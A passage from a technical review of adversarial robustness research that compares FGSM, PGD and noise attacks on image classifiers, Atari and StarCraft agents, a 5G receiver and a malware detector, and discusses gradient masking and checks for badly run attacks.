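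Shorter perturbations can't be the only thing that helps, because a later remedy, N-FGSM, also counters catastrophic overfitting. It omits the projection and strengthens the perturbation, so its perturbations should be longer than FGSM's. GradAlign targets the bend itself by training the network to have similar loss gradients at the clean and perturbed images. Other methods choose better starting points, using either a learned rule or perturbations saved from earlier passes through the data.

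*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these remedies and concludes that they don't adequately explain the mechanism. The bend in the loss explains well why FGSM doesn't reveal the collapse, but not why training starts to bend the loss.

### Why surviving PGD is only an upper bound

Accuracy under an attack is the share of images on which that attack failed. A better attack might succeed on some of them, so the network's accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation can be lower but never higher. For example, at ε = 16, the one-step-trained Inception network had an accuracy of 73.9% under the one-step attack and 23.2% under the basic iterative method. Aiming the same number of steps at the least likely class reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so even the 23.2% figure overstated the network's robustness.

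Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD often comes close to the maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, although the perturbations were far apart. Some pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, which an FGSM perturbation never does. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies only on gradients. As they acknowledged, this search can't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients.

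Researchers therefore commonly test image classifiers with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It combines two versions of AutoPGD with different losses, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, the gradient-free random search described earlier. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These accuracies are still upper bounds, because another attack may find more errors, and RobustBench also records the lower figures when one does.

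All these figures apply to one norm and one budget. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that PGD training protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier with a budget of ε = 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) tried to extend its protection by retraining it at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, but training failed above 0.3. It was bound to fail at 0.5, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image a uniform grey.

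### Retraining a Pong agent

Kos and Song took their A3C agent, which had learned to play Pong on clean frames, and trained it further with either noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM (ε = 0.001 or 0.005) on every frame. They then fixed the weights and tested the agent under FGSM with ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

Both kinds of retraining could make the agent resistant to FGSM if the training perturbations were large enough, and FGSM retraining seemed to work better. FGSM retraining also protected the agent against perturbation budgets (ε) much larger or smaller than the one used in retraining. Kurakin and colleagues, by contrast, found that training photograph classifiers at one fixed ε made them robust only at that ε.

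The noise was 10 to 100 times the size of the FGSM budgets, which probably explains why it helped. The formula from Ford and colleagues allows a rough check. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of noisy frames and its decision boundary is flat, the nearest mistake is 2.3 standard deviations away. Noise with β = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.029, so that mistake is 0.067 away. On a frame of 1,764 pixels, an FGSM perturbation has a length of 42ε, so it would reach the mistake at ε = 0.0016. By this estimate, the noise should protect the agent at ε = 0.001 but not at 0.005 or 0.01. With β = 0.05, it shouldn't quite protect the agent even at 0.001.

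Kos and Song also mapped the retrained agents' actions around one frame and found them, if anything, more fragmented than before. Catastrophic overfitting would produce this combination of high performance under FGSM and an irregular decision boundary. However, a single frame is weak evidence for it, and Kos and Song didn't test PGD, though they warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still work.

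### Atari agents that resist PGD after one-step training

Fischer and colleagues tested FGSM-trained agents with PGD, and most of the protection carried over. Training a DQN directly on perturbed frames can stop it from learning the game, so they used two networks. The first learns Q-values from clean frames in the usual way. The second, which plays the game, learns to choose the same actions as the first from frames perturbed by FGSM.

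All the attacks had a budget of ε = 0.004. The table gives average scores over 15 games:

| Game | Ordinary agent: no attack | FGSM | 50-step PGD | FGSM-trained agent: no attack | FGSM | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 93.3 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 17 | 3 | 113 | 97 | 160 |
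| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 0 | 11,920 | 11,560 | 7,660 |

On the first three games, 50 steps harmed the trained agent no more than one step did. The Bank Heist and Road Runner scores varied too much between games to show a difference.

The small budget is the most likely reason. An ε of 0.004 is about one brightness level, and the loss may be almost linear over such a short distance, in which case FGSM and PGD would find nearly the same perturbation. Classifiers trained on FGSM with small steps also avoided the collapse. PGD was also a weak attack here, because its 50 steps added up to only ε. A test with larger steps and random restarts would be more convincing.

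Fischer and colleagues also trained agents whose resistance they could prove. Their method replaces each pixel with the full range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range for each action's score. If the chosen action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, no permitted perturbation can change the decision. This gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas a failed attack gives only an upper bound.

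In the five games, these agents' decisions were provably safe against changes of 1.1 to 2.0 brightness levels per pixel, averaged over the frames tested. For ordinary agents, the provable limit was close to zero. Gaining this guarantee lowered the Freeway score only slightly, from 33.0 to 32.5, but lowered the Pong score from 20.2 to 5.1.

### Cross-tests on teams of agents

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared many more combinations of training and test attack. Their agents control teams of 3 to 10 units in battles from the video game StarCraft II, and each agent observes between 30 and 162 numbers. The training methods included:

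- Noise: at each time step, one randomly chosen agent receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- FGSM: one randomly chosen agent receives an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.1, which lowers the estimated value of its chosen action.
- Learned attacker: a second network learns which perturbations reduce the team's reward.
- Interaction-breaking: the attacker hides what some agents can observe about their teammates and changes some of their actions.

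The random test attack combines noise on observations with occasional random actions. The Wolfpack attack changes actions only, first for one agent and then for the teammates best placed to help it. These are the percentages of battles won, averaged over the study's six main scenarios:

| Trained on | No attack | Random | FGSM | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 72 | 74 | 40 | 6 |
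| Noise | 97 | 80 | 87 | 55 | 5 |
| FGSM | 97 | 84 | 97 | 61 | 9 |
| Learned attacker | 97 | 81 | 91 | 63 | 11 |
| Interaction-breaking | 99 | 89 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

In five of the six scenarios, FGSM training protected the teams against the random attack better than noise training did. Noise training gave more than half as much protection against FGSM as FGSM training did. Noise is a more serious disturbance with so few inputs than it is on images, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 has about the same Euclidean length as FGSM with ε = 0.1.

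None of the three methods that train only on perturbed observations helped much against the interaction-breaking attack. That attack erases information and overrides actions, which no perturbation of 0.1 could do. An FGSM-trained classifier, by contrast, fails under PGD because PGD searches the same range of perturbations more thoroughly than FGSM does.

Adversarial training with FGSM added much less training time here than it does for classifiers, probably because the attack targets only one agent at a time and running the game already takes much of the time. Training took 47 hours on average without an attack and 55 hours with FGSM, or 15% more. Training against a learned attacker took 106 hours.

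Training against a stronger attack didn't always make a team more robust. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden observations in their training method with noise or FGSM, then tested the teams with one unit disabled. In a battle of eight soldiers against eight, teams trained with noise won 78% of the time and those trained with FGSM won only 39%. In a larger battle with mixed units, the noise teams won 72% and the FGSM teams 78%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

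The study has no PGD test, so it can't show whether the FGSM-trained teams are robust within the budget or have only learned to withstand a single-step attack. They won 97% of battles both with and without FGSM, which is compatible with either explanation. Their improvement against the random and Wolfpack attacks suggests that at least some of the robustness is real. But on a harder version of the benchmark, one FGSM-trained team won 70% of its battles under FGSM and only 57% without an attack. That resembles label leaking, although the result without an attack varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

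## When does the usual ordering fail?

FGSM sometimes does more harm than PGD, and random noise sometimes does as much as either. This can happen when the network's gradients are useless to the attacker, when the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network, or when the attack loss poorly predicts the harm. A badly run PGD attack can produce the same results, so an experimenter should rule that out before reporting an exception.

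### Gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although harmful perturbations exist. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM then returns the clean image, and PGD stays at its random starting point, which makes it equivalent to random noise. Noise still pushes some pixels past a rounding threshold, so it can do as much harm as PGD and more than FGSM. The classifier may still be as fragile as it was before the rounding.

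Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes this problem. They found three causes and a way around each:

- **Missing or wrong gradients**, as in the rounding example. The attacker runs the defence normally on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Rounding barely changes an image, so the attacker can simply pretend on the backward pass that it does nothing.
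- **Random gradients.** If the defence alters the image at random, a gradient from one draw may be misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, as EOTPGD does for agents that choose their commands at random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences run a network over and over, feeding each output back in, and the gradient shrinks or grows out of control on the way back. The attacker searches only among images that this loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through it.

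*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that a defence's design creates. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy. One of the other two defences was Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

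Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack that doesn't use the weights does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more tries, finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

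None of these signs could appear if the gradient attack always found the worst permitted perturbation, so each one shows that the search has failed, but not why. PGD can do worse than FGSM even on a perfectly smooth loss if it stops at a minor peak, as in the earlier single-input example. The last sign also appears when FGSM is used on some ordinary, undefended networks, such as the ResNet50 that Räber and colleagues tested, so the budget test is more informative with PGD.

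A defence can also mask its gradients without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue this about defences that inject random noise into a network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They complain that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case.

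*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests classifiers that imitate how the eye samples a scene. It reports that five-step PGD always succeeded at least as often as FGSM, and concludes that gradient masking is probably not a problem. This comparison would detect masking that hinders PGD but not FGSM, but it would miss masking that weakens both attacks equally.

### A radio receiver on which gradients do no better than noise

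In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) found masking that nobody had added as a defence. They attacked simulated 5G receivers, which turn a distorted radio signal back into bits in two stages. First, a neural network estimates each bit as a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), a number whose sign gives the bit and whose size gives the network's confidence. A standard error-correcting decoder then repairs wrong bits over ten rounds, adjusting each bit's estimate using the estimates for related bits.

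The attacker adds a perturbation to the received signal, which consists of 3,584 complex numbers, or 7,168 real numbers. An ℓ2 budget, given in decibels (dB), limits the perturbation's power relative to the signal's. At −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, and at 0 dB it has the same power. Each block carries 1,392 bits of information, and harm is the share of blocks that the receiver fails to decode.

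Saini and colleagues first used the obvious attack loss, the cross-entropy of the decoder's final output. They compared Gaussian noise, a single gradient step and 100-step PGD at the same power, and the three error curves were nearly identical. None of the attacks did measurable harm at −8 dB or below, and all three ruined almost every block at 0 dB.

If the loss were linear, the single-step attack should have easily beaten noise. It started from a random perturbation of full length, added a gradient step of the same length, and scaled the sum back to the budget. In 7,168 dimensions, the random perturbation and the gradient step are almost at right angles, so the result keeps about 71% of the best possible effect. By the √d rule, that is about 60 times the typical effect of noise.

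The researchers then measured the gradient at the clean signal, averaged over ten simulated radio channels. A channel is the way the surroundings distort the signal between transmitter and receiver. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient's length was about 10⁻⁷ on one receiver and 10⁻⁹ on the other. When they computed the loss after each decoding round instead, the length on the first receiver fell from about 10⁻³ after one round to 10⁻⁷ after five.

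PGD rescales every gradient to the same length, so a small gradient doesn't by itself weaken the attack. But Saini and colleagues describe these gradient lengths as the numerical floor, and rounding errors at that level could easily obscure the true direction. Rescaling would then turn the rounding error into a full-sized step in a practically random direction, which would explain why 100 steps did no better than noise.

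They blame the decoder's update rule, which combines two estimates a and b as

a ⊞ b = 2 tanh⁻¹( tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2) )

The function tanh is almost flat for large inputs, so confident estimates pass back almost no gradient through it. But this may be only part of the cause, because the steepness of tanh⁻¹ near 1 makes up for much of the flatness. With a = 10 and b = 12, a small increase in a still raises the result by 88% of that increase in exact arithmetic. The cross-entropy also flattens as confidence grows. For a correctly decoded bit with an LLR of size ℓ, its slope is 1/(1 + e^ℓ), or about 10⁻⁷ when ℓ = 16. The decoder grows more confident with every round, so the loss would fade from round to round even if the gradient passed through the decoder intact.

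Both explanations suggest attacking an earlier stage, and the researchers tried two ways of doing so. One adds up the cross-entropy after all ten rounds, so that the early rounds, which still have useful gradients, determine the direction. The other ignores the decoder and attacks the LLRs that enter it:

L = average over bits of max(0, m − s · LLR)

Here s is +1 or −1 according to the correct bit, and m = 2 is a margin. A bit contributes to this loss if it is wrong, or right with a confidence below 2, and its slope doesn't fade. The gradient of this loss was about 10⁻³ on both receivers. The table gives the power at which each attack caused errors in about half of the blocks on the larger receiver:

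| Attack | Power relative to signal | Length compared with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.5 dB (71%) | 1 |
| PGD, loss summed over decoding rounds | −5 dB (32%) | 0.67 |
| PGD, loss on the decoder's input | −10 dB (10%) | 0.38 |

So the receiver was less robust than the first attacks suggested. The smaller receiver showed the same pattern, despite having a different design and less than a seventh as many parameters.

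These error curves were measured on channels that the attacker hadn't seen when computing the perturbation, so a perturbation can fail simply because it fits the old channels too closely. Perturbations computed with the summed loss failed this way. At −12 dB they caused errors in nearly every block on the channels used to compute them, but in only 0.014% of blocks on new ones. The matching curves for noise, one step and 100 steps are therefore not enough to diagnose masking. The measured gradients are better evidence, since they don't depend on new channels. Testing the original loss's perturbations on the channels used to compute them would settle the matter, but the paper gives same-channel results only for the two replacement losses.

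The receiver would also have passed most of the checks for the five warning signs. One attack step was no better than 100, a larger budget raised the error rate, and the strongest perturbations corrupted almost every block. The problem became visible because the experiment included noise at the same power. Without that comparison, the receiver would have looked very robust.

### Perturbations computed on another network

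In a transfer attack, extra steps may fit the perturbation to details of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Suppose a loss depends equally on 100 inputs, and the gradients of the substitute and the target agree in sign on 70 of them. An FGSM perturbation computed on the substitute raises the target's loss through 70 inputs and lowers it through 30, so it keeps 40% of its full effect. PGD then reverses 20 of the signs because the substitute's loss is curved. If the target's loss is linear there and the 20 are random, 14 of the reversals undo a correct sign and 6 fix a wrong one. The signs now agree on 62 inputs, and the effect on the target drops to 24%, although PGD has done better on the substitute.

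*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al., 2016) reported that one-step perturbations tended to transfer better between photograph classifiers than many-step ones. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) still describes a general trade-off, in which iterative attacks are stronger on the network they were computed for and weaker on others. It says that earlier work has proved this, but the evidence is experimental and concerns the plain versions of the attacks.

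In 2018 Yinpeng Dong and co-authors introduced a remedy, which Inkawhich and colleagues later used against game-playing agents. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

and steps in the direction of the signs of g instead of the signs of the latest gradient. The constant μ sets how much of the old total survives each step. The purpose of this momentum is to steady the direction and to stop the attack from overfitting to the substitute. Take an input whose rescaled gradient alternates between +0.3 and −0.2. Plain PGD moves it up, then down, and gets nowhere. With μ = 1 the running totals are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so all four steps go up. An input whose gradient only flips because of small bends in the substitute's loss therefore ends up where its average gradient points.

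Recent work on transfer builds on many-step attacks with changes of this kind, and rarely goes back to a single step:

- *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) tracks the success rate as the number of steps grows. Momentum made it more stable, and shrinking the steps over the course of the attack improved transfer further, whether the attacker used one substitute or several.
- *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which attacks medical-image classifiers, finds it effective to combine the gradients of several substitutes, because this reduces overfitting to any one of them. Another of its attacks samples the gradient at nearby points to make it less erratic.

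FGSM's advantage in transfer is thus mostly over plain PGD. A comparison that leaves out iterative attacks with momentum may show that FGSM transfers better than plain PGD, but it can't show that extra steps are useless.

#### Transfer between agents

Huang and colleagues tested transfer on their Atari agents in two ways. In one, the attacker computed the perturbation on a substitute agent trained with the same algorithm but from different starting weights. In the other, the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. Attacks did less harm when the attacker knew less, so white-box attacks reduced the return most, followed by attacks using the same algorithm and then those using a different one. Even attacks using a different algorithm reduced the return significantly in most games, especially at larger budgets.

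Under the ℓ1 budget, which lets the attacker change a few pixels by a large amount, attacks computed on a substitute network trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as attacks computed from the target's own weights for most games and algorithms. This is probably because such a change affects something any competent player must respond to. A fake ball in Pong should mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern across the whole screen depends more on the weights of one network. Huang and colleagues used only one-step attacks, so we can't tell from their results whether PGD would have transferred better or worse.

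Inkawhich and colleagues tested a less informed attacker, which can alter the frames but has no access to the game and so can't train a substitute agent by playing. It can observe only the frames and, in some versions, the agent's actions or rewards. From these it trains a network to predict the next frame, the future reward or the agent's next action. They report that perturbations computed on such networks significantly reduced the agents' scores, although the frame and reward predictors don't choose actions. They think the substitute only needs to have learned to use the same features of the picture as the target, even if their decision boundaries differ.

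#### A malware detector that FGSM fools more often

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, report a clear reversal, with FGSM outperforming PGD at all eight budgets tested, from 0.01 to 0.20. They attacked a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, that labels computer programs as harmful or harmless from 30 measurements. A forest has no gradient, so they trained a small neural network on the forest's answers and used that network to compute the perturbations. Averaged over the eight budgets, FGSM made the forest misclassify 36.6% of programs, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

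The obvious explanation is that PGD overfitted to the substitute. If so, PGD should have fooled the substitute more often than FGSM did. The paper gives a transfer score for each attack, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the substitute. Dividing the first rate by the score recovers the second:

| ε | FGSM, forest | PGD, forest | FGSM, substitute (implied) | PGD, substitute (implied) |
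|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 65.9% |

The implied success rate on the substitute is about 66% for both attacks at every budget, including the four left out of the table. A twentyfold increase in ε should have changed it. Alevcan and colleagues write that this rate rose with the budget, which contradicts these figures. They may have divided every result by one fixed number. The published figures don't show that PGD fitted the substitute better, so they can't support the overfitting explanation.

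The success rates on the forest also need adjusting, because they count every program the forest got wrong, and it gets 11.8% wrong without an attack. At ε = 0.01, FGSM therefore added about 7 percentage points and PGD about 4. PGD's perturbations were also about 21% shorter in Euclidean length. Comparing the two attacks at equal length instead of equal ε, with linear interpolation between the tested budgets, reduces the average gap over the seven larger budgets from about 6 points to about 3.

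A gap remains, so FGSM may well have transferred better here. But the study covers one pair of models and has no random-noise attack. A decision tree compares each measurement with fixed thresholds, and a random change of the right size can cross one too. Without a random-noise attack at the same budget, we can't tell how much the substitute's gradient contributed to either result.

A better test of overfitting would record the attack's success on the substitute and on the target after every PGD step. If success keeps rising on the substitute while it falls on the target, the attack is overfitting. If success stays low on both, PGD is failing on the substitute, so transfer isn't the problem.

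### Harm that the attack loss doesn't measure

PGD can also find a higher attack loss than FGSM and still do less harm. The largest apparent reversal on agents comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, in which four agents have to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window in three channels, which show obstacles, other agents and a hint about the direction of its goal. These 75 values are each 0 or 1. At every step, the agent waits or moves in one of four directions. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals, measured over 30 episodes.

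The unprotected team succeeded 95.8% of the time without an attack. According to the paper's introduction, a single sign-gradient step with ε = 0.20 cut this to 2.5%, or 3 of 120 agents. With ten-step PGD at the same ε, run from five random starts, the success rate was still 72.5% in the worst of the five runs. Even at ε = 0.30, it was 42.5%. With 120 agents in each test, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 70 points, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

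The 2.5% may come from an attack other than FGSM. The table cited for it in the introduction gives the worst result across 21 attack settings without naming the setting. Those settings include FGSM and PGD at five budgets each, Gaussian noise, random black and white values, and "dropout", which removes whole channels. Dropout has no ε, and an agent that loses the hint about its goal could easily wander until time runs out. However, the paper illustrates one episode under FGSM at ε = 0.20, in which the unprotected team reached only one of its four goals. This suggests FGSM does considerable harm, but a single episode can't confirm a rate of 2.5%.

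The adversarially trained team's results also hint that PGD wasn't the strongest attack tested. Its worst result over the 21 settings was 59.2%, lower than the 68.3% it kept under five-start PGD at ε = 0.30.

#### Possible explanations

If the introduction is right, short steps can't explain PGD's weak result. The observations contain only zeros and ones, and the attacker must keep every value between 0 and 1, so each value can move in only one direction, by at most ε. PGD's ten steps add up to 2ε, enough to cross that range twice.

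What follows is conjecture. FGSM has no random component, so it adds the same perturbation whenever an agent receives the same observation. If the perturbation makes an agent wait while its neighbours are also stuck, its next observation is identical, and it keeps waiting until the episode ends. PGD draws a new random start at every step, so it may fail occasionally even when the observation hasn't changed. The agent then moves, receives a new observation and escapes the loop.

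An attack that fails only rarely can still let the agent reach its goal. Suppose an agent needs six successful moves to get there, and PGD blocks each attempt with a probability of 85%, independently of the others. In a 64-step episode, the agent makes about ten successful moves on average, and it reaches its goal in 93% of episodes. An attack that blocks the agent at only one point on its route, but always succeeds there, would stop it in every episode. In this example, PGD would do far less harm even though it changes far more actions.

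The five restarts wouldn't have corrected this, because each was a separate run of 30 episodes with one random start per observation. A stronger attacker would try five starts at every observation and keep the best. In the example, the chance of all five failing would be 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000, so the agent would almost never move.

Another possibility is that the two attacks cause different wrong actions, since the loss does not weight blocking a corridor more heavily than taking a detour. Recording which actions each attack produced, and how often an agent repeated the same action in the same place, would help distinguish between these explanations.

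#### Choosing a loss closer to the harm

Duan and colleagues make the related criticism that most attacks on agents compute their loss from a single action, either a sampled one or the most probable one, and so miss weaknesses elsewhere in the agent's distribution of actions.

An attacker can instead specify what the agent should do. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a two-stage attack that does this. The attacker first trains a deceptive policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim copies that policy. The attack reduced returns clearly more than two attacks that only push the agent away from its normal action, one of them a version of MAD. In Walker2d, it made the robot move backwards and earn a negative return.

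PGD was generally stronger than FGSM when the deceptive policy was the target. We would expect this if the loss is the problem in cases where extra steps don't help. With this target, a higher loss means that the agent behaves more like one that fails on purpose, so a better search for a high loss should usually do more harm.

### Checking a PGD run

An experimenter who sees FGSM beat PGD should first compare their attack losses on a fixed set of clean observations, not over whole episodes. If PGD reaches a lower loss than FGSM on many of the observations, its search is failing to maximize the loss. If PGD reaches a higher loss but the agent also earns a higher return under PGD, the more likely problem is that the loss is a poor measure of damage to the return.

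The following checks can then narrow down the cause. All of them should keep the network, norm and budget the same.

| Check | Result that points to a badly run PGD |
|---|---|
| More steps | The loss is still rising at the original last step |
| Other step sizes | A different step size reaches a clearly higher loss |
| Random restarts | Different starts end at very different losses |
| Another attack loss | The harm rises sharply |
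| FGSM point as a candidate | PGD often keeps the FGSM point instead of its own |

PGD should take enough steps for the loss to level off. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. In the driving tasks of Duan and colleagues, 50 steps were too few for PGD to match FGSM. But extra steps don't help when the gradient is useless, as with the radio receiver.

Step size should be checked separately, because attacks with more steps often use smaller ones. For example, going from 10 steps of ε/10 to 100 steps of ε/100 leaves the total distance the attack can move at ε, when it should be at least 2ε. A few larger steps are also worth trying, because they can pass over a minor peak.

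Restarts are most useful against agents when the attacker tries several perturbations at each observation and keeps the most harmful one, which makes the attack itself stronger. The path-finding study instead took the worst of several complete runs, which mainly measures how much luck affects the result. The comparison will favour PGD unless random noise gets the same number of tries.

When noise, FGSM and PGD all do about the same harm, the most informative check is to switch to a loss that avoids whatever part of the network might be blocking the gradient, such as a rounding step or the receiver's decoder. If the gradient attacks then do much more harm than noise at the same budget, the original result was due to gradient masking. If they don't, the network may be robust, although an attack using another loss could still succeed.

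Adding the FGSM point to PGD's candidates would test whether a poor search explains why FGSM does more harm. For the path-finding team, this would take 30 episodes of up to 64 steps with four agents, or at most 7,680 observations. At about 35 forward passes for each observation, that is around 270,000 passes through a very small network, which an ordinary computer could probably finish within minutes. If the team still reached far more goals under PGD than under FGSM, the reversal would be real and not the result of a poor search.
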